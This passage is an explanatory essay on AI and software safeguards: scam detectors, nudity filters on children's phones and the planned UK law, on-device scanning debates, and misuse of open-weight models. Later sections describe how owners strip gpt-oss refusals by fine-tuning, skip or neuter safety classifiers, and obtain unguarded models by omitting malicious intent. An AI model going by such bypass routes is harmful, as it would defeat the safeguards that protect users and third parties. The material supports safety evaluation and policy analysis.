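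Scammers can reword a message more easily than they can hide that they are sending thousands. Google can suspend senders who break its terms, and ScamShield blocks calls and filters texts from numbers that people have reported. Scammers can't privately test ways around these checks, because the checks depend on records that aren't on the phone.

Such checks need information from users, so Google Messages sends some data off the phone. They also work poorly against a number that nobody has reported yet. AntiScam Pango can flag a new number because it analyzes the content, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

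Confirming who the sender is can work even better than judging what they say. Android now checks with participating banks' apps whether the bank started a call, and hangs up if it didn't, according to Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026). Callers can't get around this check by choosing different words, but it protects only customers of participating banks. Banco do Brasil says its work with Google has already helped to stop fraudulent calls before they reached customers, but gives no figures. Singapore is trying something similar for government calls. Its digital ministry, MDDI, says the police began a pilot on 2 November 2026 in which official calls come from numbers with a common prefix.

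Measures of this kind may already have reduced scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. The police credit efforts to stop scammers from reaching victims, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. AntiScam Pango can't have contributed, because it didn't exist yet.

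Google is also moving part of the content check to its servers. Help Net Security describes an optional mode, Enhanced protection, in which larger Gemini models in the cloud assess conversations with unknown senders. Google says it can't read the data. Scammers can't copy a model that stays on a server, but they could still send messages to their own phone and see which ones trigger a warning. Owners who choose this mode get a stronger detector but lose the assurance that their messages never leave the phone.

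### Leaving the decision to the recipient

All of these detectors make mistakes, which is one reason most of them warn the owner instead of deleting anything. Wrongly deleting a message could make the owner miss a job offer, which is worse than losing a moment to a false warning. The maker can so set a lower threshold for a warning than for a block and catch more real scams, as long as the warnings don't become so frequent that people stop reading them. Pango can use the owner's contact list to reduce unnecessary alerts, and WhatsApp stops flagging a chat once the owner marks it as trusted.

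Leaving the decision to the recipient works well for nude pictures. Recipients know whether they want to see a picture from a given sender, and the blur gives them time to decide. With a scam, the person deciding is the one being deceived. Someone who has spent weeks talking to a supposed romantic partner may trust that person more than an app's warning, and may have marked the chat as trusted long before the first request for money.

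A warning can still work if it arrives in time. Google describes an IT professional in California who stayed on the line with a caller who claimed to be from his bank and knew his name and address. A Scam Detection warning made him stop and check his account in the bank's own app, where he found no suspicious charge. Google chose this example to promote the feature, and it hasn't published how often people ignore the warnings.

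People may also assume a message is safe if no warning appears, which would make a scam tested against the detector more convincing than if there were no detector. GovTech advises Pango's users not to treat the lack of a warning as a guarantee of safety. It tells those in doubt to ask someone they trust through another channel, preferably face to face, or call the ScamShield helpline.

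## Nudity blocking on children's phones: the HMD Fuse and the planned UK law

Adults can choose whether to look at a picture that a filter has blurred, but some parents, and now the British government, want filters on children's phones that don't give the child that choice. The child may want the filter off out of curiosity or because somebody is pressuring them for a picture. The filter therefore has to keep working even when the person holding the phone wants it off, which a guard for a recipe app or a payment agent rarely has to do.

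### A filter that only the parent can turn off

The HMD Fuse is a phone for teenagers from HMD, the Finnish company best known for making Nokia phones. Its nudity filter, HarmBlock, comes from the British firm SafeToNet. According to HMD's *How does the HarmBlock AI function?*, the filter stops the camera from taking nude pictures, blocks the screen when nudity appears on it, blocks access to websites that contain nudity, and searches the phone's storage for nude files and deletes them.

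The screen check has the widest coverage because it doesn't depend on the apps. It takes a snapshot of the screen every six or seven seconds, according to TechRadar's *'It could change lives'*. If it detects nudity, it blocks the whole screen and closes any communication app, which cuts off a video call or live stream. Encryption doesn't prevent this check, since the phone has to decrypt a message to display it.

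HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?* explains that the filter is part of the operating system, so the child can't uninstall it, and that the only way to stop it is through the parent's app. A factory reset shouldn't remove it either.

The parent's app also helps protect the child. The Fuse starts with almost no smart functions, and the parent decides which apps to add and, according to HMD, who may call or text the child. A stranger can't ask for a picture through an app that isn't on the phone. Like the permission limits on a phone agent, these controls work even when the classifier recognises nothing.

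### "Zero loopholes"

At the phone's launch, SafeToNet's founder, Richard Pursey, said that HarmBlock "can't be removed, tricked, or worked around" and that it protects children "with zero loopholes". HMD is more careful, saying in *What is the purpose of the HarmBlock AI?* that the filter "cannot guarantee 100% accuracy". SafeToNet itself acknowledges in *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* that HarmBlock sometimes misses harmful pictures and blocks harmless ones.

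Pursey confuses whether the filter keeps running with whether it detects nudity. HMD has a good case that the filter keeps running, at least when the child can't get into the parent's app. But by SafeToNet's own account the filter misses some pictures, and each miss is a loophole.

SafeToNet's *Engineering* reports that the filter had a recall of 92.78% and a false positive rate of 0.54% on a test set that the company assembled itself. This means it missed about one nude picture in 14. The company also reports 97.78% accuracy, which fits the other two figures only if about a quarter of the test items were nude. The share must be far smaller on most children's phones, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones.

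Suppose a teenager uses the phone for three hours a day. At one snapshot every 6.5 seconds, the filter classifies about 1,660 screens, and at a false positive rate of 0.54% it wrongly blocks about nine of them. The real number is probably lower, because most screens show text and menus that look nothing like nudity. The mistakes would also cluster, with one swimming video triggering the filter repeatedly.

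Wrongly flagging a stored photo is worse, because HMD says the filter deletes the file. At the same rate, a teenager with 2,000 harmless photos would lose about 11 of them. SafeToNet mentions quarantine as well as blocking on its page, and quarantine would be better for doubtful photos if the parent could restore them.

The interval between snapshots also lets a nude picture stay on the screen for several seconds before the filter reacts. TechRadar's reporter tried the phone and found the filter "remarkably effective", acting within seconds and returning to the previous screen. That is fast enough to interrupt a video call, but a child who didn't want to see the picture may already have been harmed by seeing it.

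### From a pledge to a planned law

The Fuse protects only children whose parents buy one, and it cost £33 a month at launch. The British government wants similar protection on every child's phone.

The UK government first made the promise on 18 December 2025, in its strategy on violence against women and girls. Its *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy* contains a pledge to make it "impossible" for children in the UK to take, send or look at nude pictures on a phone. Ministers planned to do this by working with technology companies. Figueiredo (2025), in *UK strategy avoids urging tech firms to add device-level nudity-blocking tools*, pointed out that the strategy itself did not call for filters on devices, although a government statement to Parliament that month named "nudity detection filters" as the means.

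In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the UK government asks the companies to detect and block nudity on children's smartphones and tablets, including those already in use. On 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave them three months to do so. If they didn't, the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possibly criminal liability for executives.

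The deadline passed in September. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including changes to their operating systems and progress towards blocking nude images instead of blurring them. She said these did not meet the scale of the crisis and announced a law. She also wants the apps that children use to prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity. Andy Burnham, who had by then replaced Starmer, backed the plan, and the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles for it:

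- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images, so the block has to cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- The only way to lift the block should be for an adult to prove their age through a robust check.

The government will reconsider whether it needs the law if the companies introduce adequate protections first. Nandy gave no date for a bill, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026).

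The default is probably the most important of the three principles. Suppose that 1,000 nude images would otherwise reach children. A filter with SafeToNet's recall would stop 186 of them if it ran only on the fifth of phones whose parents had turned it on, and 881 if it were on by default and ran on 95% of phones. Even a perfect classifier would stop only 200 if it ran on a fifth of phones.

By November, campaigners were asking the government to go further and block child sexual abuse material on every device sold in Britain, including adults' devices, according to LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain*. LBC's *Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* reports that Nandy said on 1 December that the government was "actively looking at" the idea. She also said she had run out of patience with technology companies that had at first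 told her the protections for children were impossible.

### What Apple and Google already offer

Apple introduced its filter, Communication Safety, in 2021. It blurs nudity and is on by default for users under 18. Apple (2026) announced in June that iOS 27 would extend it to gore and violence. Google's sensitive content warnings cover less because they work only in Google Messages. Google prevents supervised children from uninstalling SafetyCore, the service behind the warnings.

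| Filter | Where it works | On by default for | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBlock on the HMD Fuse | Camera, screen, websites and stored files | Every child with the phone | The parent |
| Apple's Communication Safety, in the UK | Messages, AirDrop, parts of FaceTime, the photo picker and some other companies' apps | Everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult | An adult who passes Apple's age check |
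| Google's sensitive content warnings | Google Messages | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | The teenager, or only the parent if the account is supervised |
| The planned UK law | Every feature and app | Everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult | An adult who passes an age check |

Apple has come closest to what the government wants. It began checking ages in the UK with iOS 26.4. People can prove they are 18 with a credit card or a scanned identity document, and Apple checks older accounts for a suitable payment method already on file, according to Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for iCloud accounts in the UK*. 404 Media reports that Apple doesn't accept debit cards or gift cards, presumably because children can have those. Adults who haven't confirmed their age get the same filters as children.

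In June the government complained that Apple's nudity detection didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services. Apple gives developers a tool for detecting nudity in their own apps, but developers can leave it out as easily as they can leave out Llama Guard.

Neither Google nor Apple has publicly rejected the plan. A Google spokesman said the company was pleased with the progress and "fully committed" to working with lawmakers, according to The Straits Times. Apple said it had shown officials its plans to strengthen Communication Safety and other tools. The newspaper also reported that both companies' filters check existing pictures for nudity, whereas the government wants to stop the camera from taking nude pictures.

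The Fuse is evidence that a phone maker can build in a nudity filter. It has a modest processor and 6 GB of memory, and SafeToNet says its model takes up less than 40 MB. Apple and Google control their operating systems at least as fully as HMD controls its version of Android, so they could build such a filter too. Preventing all nude images would be much harder.

### Whom "impossible" would have to stop

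The easiest case is a curious child who will try a search or open a link but won't work hard to get round a block. A filter that is on by default and has no off switch will stop most of these attempts, but not all. If the child comes across ten nude pictures and the filter has an independent 7.22% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9278¹⁰, or about 53%.

A determined teenager will keep looking until something gets through, or try to learn the parent's password. The Fuse makes the filter harder to avoid because the teenager can't just switch it off or delete it. Under the planned law, the teenager would most obviously target the age check. The filter might still reduce how much nudity such a teenager sees, but it would not make seeing it impossible.

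In grooming cases, the child is both the victim and the person holding the phone. The National Crime Agency says that many of its most serious cases begin when an offender coerces a child into making sexual images and then uses them for blackmail. Reports of sexual extortion to a British service that helps children remove such images rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025, according to the UK government. The offender can't touch the phone, but can tell the child to change any setting that the child controls.

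If only a parent can turn off the filter, a groomer can't get the child to do it. The offender also has no picture to use for blackmail if the filter stops the camera from taking one.

The groomer can still tell the child to use another device, or do without the child's camera. According to the UK government, 19% of the children who reported images to the same service between January and September 2025 said that someone had used AI to manipulate some or all of the images. An offender can make such a fake from an ordinary photo of the child clothed, on a computer that doesn't run the filter.

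Offenders who contact many children may move on to another child when one child's phone blocks nude images. The filter then protects the child who has it but leaves the next one exposed. A law that covered nearly every child's phone would leave offenders far fewer unprotected children to target, which a product for the most careful parents can't do.

Adults who lend their accounts are harder to deal with. An age check shows that an adult once passed it but doesn't identify who is using the phone now. A parent might hand down an old phone without signing out. In the forum thread *iOS 26.4 under 18 age restrictions on iPhone, iPad* (2026), one person reported that confirming their age on an iPhone unlocked every device on the same Apple account. If this is generally true, a child using a tablet on a parent's account gets the parent's settings. Repeating the check often would help, but it would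 annoy adults and require more personal data.

Neither the Fuse nor the planned law protects a child from an abusive parent, because the parent controls the nudity blocking on the Fuse and could pass any age check.

A child can get around the filter by using another device, such as a friend's phone or an old laptop. The June plan covered smartphones and tablets, and Nandy said in September that the government still had to decide which devices the law would apply to. Her plan to put duties on apps could help, because an app that blocks nudity for child accounts can do so on any device where the child signs in.

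### Supervised accounts and apps that undress people

Children can also cause the harm, for example by making a fake nude of a classmate. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, a test of whether parental controls keep apps that can do this away from children. The researchers used four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and one of each pair had parental controls. They ran the same 14 searches from every account, downloaded the first 15 apps from each and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

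IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026) reports that the supervised Apple account reached 24 apps that the group counted as able to undress people in photos, and the supervised Google account reached 51. The four accounts together reached 135. A parent had to approve each download, and the researchers, acting as a trusting parent, approved any app rated suitable for a 13-year-old.

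Those counts use a broad definition that includes apps that can put a person in a bikini or lingerie, and some of the apps couldn't produce full nudity. Apple objected that several were mainstream photo editors with legitimate uses. A fake picture of a classmate in underwear might still hurt them badly, but a nudity filter might let it through.

The main weakness was the age rating. Both stores rely on developers to describe their own apps, and one app rated suitable for four-year-olds could produce nude images. Digital Trends' *Think parental controls keep kids away from nudify apps?* (2026) reports that Google's unsupervised account reached 47 apps, fewer than the supervised one, probably because the controls hid adult-rated apps from the search results and wrongly rated apps took their places.

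By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps from its store and Google six, but all of them still worked on the test phones. The researchers also bought subscriptions with gift cards, and neither company notified the parent. Apple said that its system should have asked for approval and that it was investigating. Apple tightened its rules on such apps on 16 October, three days before the group published its results. In November, three US senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta to complain that their safeguards were inadequate, according to UA.News' *US senators rebuke Apple and Google over weak child protection*.

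The parental controls in this test were on and the child could not turn them off, but they failed because they relied on the developer's own age rating. A filter like HarmBlock classifies the picture itself, so a false age rating wouldn't affect it. The test didn't include HarmBlock or measure Apple's nudity detection, so it can't show how many of the fakes either would have caught.

### Blocking a picture and reporting its owner

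Software that can recognise a nude picture on a phone could also report it to someone. Privacy experts have warned that the UK law would mean scanning on people's devices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). The dispute goes back to a plan Apple announced in August 2021.

Apple planned to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as iPhones backed them up to iCloud. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, which stays nearly the same when the photo is resized, and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. If an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would review them and report confirmed cases to a US child protection organisation. Owners could have avoided the check by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

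Two months later, 14 security researchers published a detailed case against the idea in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that this kind of scanning acts against the device's user, unlike antivirus software, which scans to protect the user. People can't inspect the list of forbidden images, so they can't tell whether a government has added lawful material it dislikes. Only a policy decision limits the search to abuse images, and a software update could extend it from pictures to text or speech. The researchers also warned that criminals, hostile states and intimate partners could exploit the scanner, and that knowledgeable offenders could evade it.

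Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It kept Communication Safety, which also classifies pictures on the phone but doesn't report them to the authorities.

The British government's reply relies mainly on that difference. In June, it said that companies must introduce the filters without threatening privacy or collecting any data, and that the device "should simply block harmful content". Pursey says that no data enters or leaves HarmBlock. Abelson and colleagues were writing about systems that reveal a match to the authorities, so their main argument does not apply to a filter that only blocks.

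Reporting would also make each false alarm much more serious. Suppose that 10 million children's phones each take five harmless photos a day. At a false positive rate of 0.54%, the filter would wrongly flag 270,000 photos daily. Blocking them would annoy many children, but reporting them would require strangers to look through all these innocent pictures of children. A correct report could also do harm, because a coerced child may have broken the law by taking the picture. The children's charity Barnardo's, which supports the government's plan, asks that children who share images get support rather than a criminal record.

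The reply doesn't resolve the concern that the scanning will expand. HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI detect and block content other than nudity?* says that the company may add other categories, and Apple has already added gore and violence to its filter. Both changes show how easily a maker can expand what a filter detects, though parents may welcome them. Making the filter report detections to the authorities would take another update. A law could forbid such reporting, and publishing the classifier, as WhatsApp does with its scam detector, would let outsiders check what it detects.

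The promise to collect no data also applies only to the filter. To lift the block, an adult has to provide a card or an identity document, or have a suitable record on file. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to these identity checks as well as to the scanning. The objection seems weak when a parent buys a Fuse for a child, but much stronger when every adult has to prove their age to remove the filter.

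Big Brother Watch objects even more strongly to the proposal to block abuse images on all phones. It calls this spyware and warns that it would censor innocent family photos, could later be used for wider surveillance, and would do nothing to bring abusers to justice. The last point follows from the government's own reply on privacy, since a filter that reports nobody does not report offenders.

Supporters answer that arrests come too late. Bailey, a former national policing lead for child protection, writes in *The technology to block online child abuse material* that by the time the police become involved, someone has already abused a child. He adds that filters on children's phones would leave most existing material in circulation, because 73% of what the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025 was not made by children themselves. Ministers often cite the charity's figure of 91%, but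 that is the share of reports in 2024 that contained any self-generated content. Both figures can be true, since one report can cover many images.

On an adult's phone, though, the filter is meant to stop the phone's owner. No parent manages the phone through a separate app, and the owner can pass an age check. An offender could look for a device without the filter or try to replace the operating system, and the people the campaigners most want to stop have the strongest reasons to do so.

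## Determined misuse: an owner running an open-weight model on a laptop

An adult can remove a safeguard more easily from a laptop than from a phone, because the administrator password is usually enough. If the owner also runs an open-weight model on the laptop, there is no app developer or service provider between the owner and the model, so the owner alone decides whether to run a classifier on the conversation.

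OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, and the larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB. OpenAI trained both to refuse harmful requests, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. OpenAI can do both with ChatGPT, which runs on its own servers.

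OpenAI also told deployers that the models lack some of the protections around its own products, and that in some contexts developers and companies "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match them. Someone who downloads gpt-oss to misuse it has no reason to follow this advice, unlike a hospital that builds an assistant on it and is responsible for what the assistant does.

### A classifier that follows its user's rules

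In October 2025, OpenAI published a companion classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes it as two open-weight models trained to label content under a user-supplied policy. Unlike Llama Guard, which comes with a fixed list of hazards, gpt-oss-safeguard has no rules of its own. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a written policy of 400 to 600 tokens. The model reasons through the policy, labels the text and can explain its decision. A gaming forum could ban or allow cheating tips by editing its policy, without retraining the model.

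A classifier that follows its operator's policy suits a platform that checks other people's posts, which is the use OpenAI had in mind. The platform wants the classifier on, and its users can't turn it off. On a private laptop, the same person writes the prompts and the policy, so an owner set on misuse can leave the classifier out or give it a policy that allows everything.

Even well-meaning owners may not bother to run the classifier. TechInformed reports that the smaller version fits in 16 GB of graphics memory, about as much as the smaller assistant needs, so a laptop with barely enough memory for one can't hold both. The classifier is also slow because it reasons before it gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where delay matters less than good, explainable labels, and OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what the larger one should read.

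Its accuracy is also modest. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

### Judging gpt-oss without its refusals

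Owners can remove both the model's refusals and the classifier, so OpenAI relied on neither when it estimated the worst that gpt-oss could do. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

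OpenAI considered an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. It then adapted the model further for biology and, separately, for cyber attacks. It did not publish any of these versions.

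On one biology test, made up of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted model scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. A developer who counted the refusals as evidence of safety would have reported that the model had no dangerous knowledge.

The adapted model did less well on other tests. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. The adapted model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model.

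Extra training for cyber attacks barely improved the model. Its scores on professional-level hacking contests rose by less than the margin of error, and it broke into none of the simulated networks unless it got hints. It never did better than o3. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which training on security problems did not fix.

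A model reaches "High", OpenAI's threshold for serious concern, in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adapted gpt-oss was below it too. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the dangers from other open-weight models, because at least one of them scored close to the adapted gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

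That comparison with rivals was cautious. OpenAI did not adapt the other models for harm, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The estimate of what gpt-oss could do is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. An attacker with better methods can also use the same weights years later, since nobody can recall them.

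### Assessments of newer models

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models the company released in 2026. Thinking Machines says that refusals can't be a lasting safeguard for open-weight models, so it also tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyber attacks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release and found no capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from models already available.

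Both companies relied partly on the argument that similar models already existed. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that small increases in risk can add up, and they advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on some test of dangerous ability, no single release adds much, but after ten releases the best score is 30 points higher. Thinking Machines also calls it insufficient to show that a model doesn't advance the frontier, and it considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use.

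Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They also object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework, without outside oversight.

Government institutes now test some of these models after release. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good at cyber attacks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Unlike OpenAI, CAISI left the model's refusals in place, so it describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

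CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block offensive tasks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. A year earlier, the adapted gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network when given no hints. The tests differ, but OpenAI's reassuring result for a 2025 model can't be applied to the open-weight models of 2026.

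### Why recall hardly matters to a determined owner

A classifier on the laptop seems almost irrelevant to determined misuse, because the owner controls the machine and can separate the classifier from the model or find another model without one. If all of this is true, the classifier will run on very few attempts at misuse, and raising its recall will stop hardly any more of them.

The owner controls models that fit on the laptop, such as gpt-oss-20b, but the most capable open-weight models are far too large to run there. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* describes a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. Most people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent those chips from a company that could ask who they were or close their account. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated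 among well-resourced attackers in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

An owner can easily leave out a separate classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer could instead build the safeguard into the model's weights, as OpenAI did with the refusals, but OpenAI's own experiment showed that a skilled attacker can remove those. Researchers have also tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that resists retraining, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best such methods withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile training. Building in the safeguard therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible.

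Attackers can avoid a safeguard by moving to another model, app or device that lacks it, which is called displacement. If OpenAI had made gpt-oss impossible to alter, attackers could have used DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models instead. But the substitute has to be good enough for their purpose. For cyber attacks, several estimates put the best open-weight models some months behind the best closed ones. The most recent is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. AISI gives two earlier ranges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate from the firm Lyptus Research.

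| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Several open models | About 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These groups used different tests and models, so the small differences between their results don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on a test of writing attacks against known flaws in Chrome, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

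Someone who wants the newest cyber capabilities has to use a closed model, at least for a while. The company running that model can put a classifier in front of it, on a server the customer doesn't control. Recall matters a great deal there, because a determined attacker can't turn the classifier off and has no equally good model to switch to. A classifier on the owner's laptop doesn't benefit from this gap between closed and open models, because the owner already has the weights of any model it could guard.

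### Owners who give up at the first refusal

Defenders of on-device safeguards can reply that most people who might misuse a model aren't determined. Many will try once, get a refusal and do something else. A safeguard that takes an evening to remove would stop these people even if it didn't stop an expert.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, by default, refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber attacks, and the released gpt-oss refused OpenAI's written questions about biological threats. A person who gave up after either model refused would have got nothing useful.

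But the refusals depend heavily on how openly the person states a bad purpose. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop working attacks on software without saying that the purpose was malicious, the model refused none of the ten tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model also refused none of the tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in offensive cyber or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Security professionals need help with much of the same work, so a stricter default would also block them.

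Many people also want models that don't refuse. Özcan and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss appeared there soon after its release. These files also undermine the deterrent. Tse and colleagues point out that one person's modified copy can reach many users, so only that person needs the skill to make it. Everyone else only has to find and download a different file.

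The number of modified models doesn't measure how many people use them for harm. Some users may be novelists who want a violent scene, or developers tired of false refusals like those that Apple's filters produce. The number also doesn't measure how many people gave up after a refusal without looking for another model. That figure would settle how well friction works, but it is hard to collect because a model running on someone's laptop sends no record to its maker.

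Friction also helps some safeguards more than others. The refusals come with gpt-oss, so the owner has to do something to avoid them. The companion classifier doesn't run until the owner installs it, and someone who won't make the effort to remove a safeguard is even less likely to make the effort to add one.

Few owners would install a safety classifier as an extra, but a developer could build one into a popular chat program for laptops, with no setting to turn it off. The classifier would then run for everyone who kept using that program. As with nudity filters on children's phones, having the classifier on by default could matter more than its recall.

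A safeguard that stops most people from misusing a model may still leave most of the harm, because the few who get past it may be the most dangerous. Someone with the skill and patience to carry out a biological attack probably also has the patience to find a modified model. But a teenager can make a fake nude picture of a classmate on impulse and without any skill, so requiring a little extra effort could prevent a large share of that harm.

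### A guard inside sealed hardware

If owners can remove a guard that is ordinary software, a maker could try putting the guard in a part of the device that owners can't alter. Two recent phone designs show what this might achieve, although neither is meant for guards.

In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a protected virtual machine that works like a separate, locked computer inside an Android phone (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). It holds the personal data that an assistant uses, such as emails and calendar entries, and is designed to keep that data safe even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. Google plans to let AI models run inside it later. AISeal protects the phone's owner, who therefore has no reason to attack it.

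*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects a company's model from theft, including by a curious device owner. It uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a secure side of the chip from the side that runs ordinary apps. The model's weights stay encrypted in storage, and only the secure side can decrypt them. In tests on a small development board, this increased the wait for the first token by an average of 5.2% to 28.3%, depending on the model and task, and slowed later tokens by less than 5%. A small guard could probably run this way without annoying users much.

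Sealing a guard would help in some cases where the owner wants protection. A scammer could no longer copy the model out of a phone and study its weights, but could still test messages against the guard on a phone. Sealing would also make the guard harder for malicious software to alter.

It would do much less against the owner. Wang and colleagues leave denial-of-service attacks, which stop the model from running, out of their threat model. That makes sense for a company worried about theft, since these attacks reveal nothing about the weights. For a guard, it leaves out the main danger, because an owner who wants to misuse the assistant only has to stop the guard from running.

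*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later TrustZone design, protects both the weights and the data inside the secure side, but it can't stop an attacker from changing what an ordinary app sends in or gets back. Even if a guard running on the secure side judged a conversation correctly, a program outside could ignore its verdict.

A maker could avoid both problems by running the model and its safety classifier together in a secure environment, so that every answer is checked before it leaves. An owner who turned off the classifier would then lose the model too. This might work for a closed model whose weights are never readable outside that environment, but it can't work for gpt-oss, because the owner can download the weights again and run them in an ordinary program.

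To prevent an owner from running an open-weight model without a safety classifier, the laptop itself would have to block every unapproved model. A model is a file of numbers, and almost any program can be written to use it, so in practice the laptop would have to block unapproved programs too. Phone makers can come close to this, but a laptop with that restriction would be useless to anyone who writes software. Even then, the owner could use an older laptop or rent a computer.

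### What can still affect determined misuse

Since the owner can remove any check on the model's answers, developers can try to limit what the model is able to do. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which a model trained on data filtered to remove text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with safeguards added after the main training.

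OpenAI's results with data filtering are less encouraging. It filtered harmful biological content from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn from. Wallace and colleagues also found that web access accounted for part of the adapted model's improvement in biology, so a model may be able to look up some of what its training left out.

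Filtering training data seems better suited to biology than to cyber attacks. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on particular findings and protocols, which a model learns from specific documents. Skill at cyber attacks appears to depend more on general software skill, which developers want their models to have. Kimi K3 may be a partial exception, since it does well on general tests but much worse on exploits. A US official alleges that Moonshot trained it on the output of Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests this may explain the gap, since that output would contain few advanced cyber attacks because Anthropic's classifiers block them. If so, Anthropic's server-side classifiers also limited what a rival's open-weight model learned.

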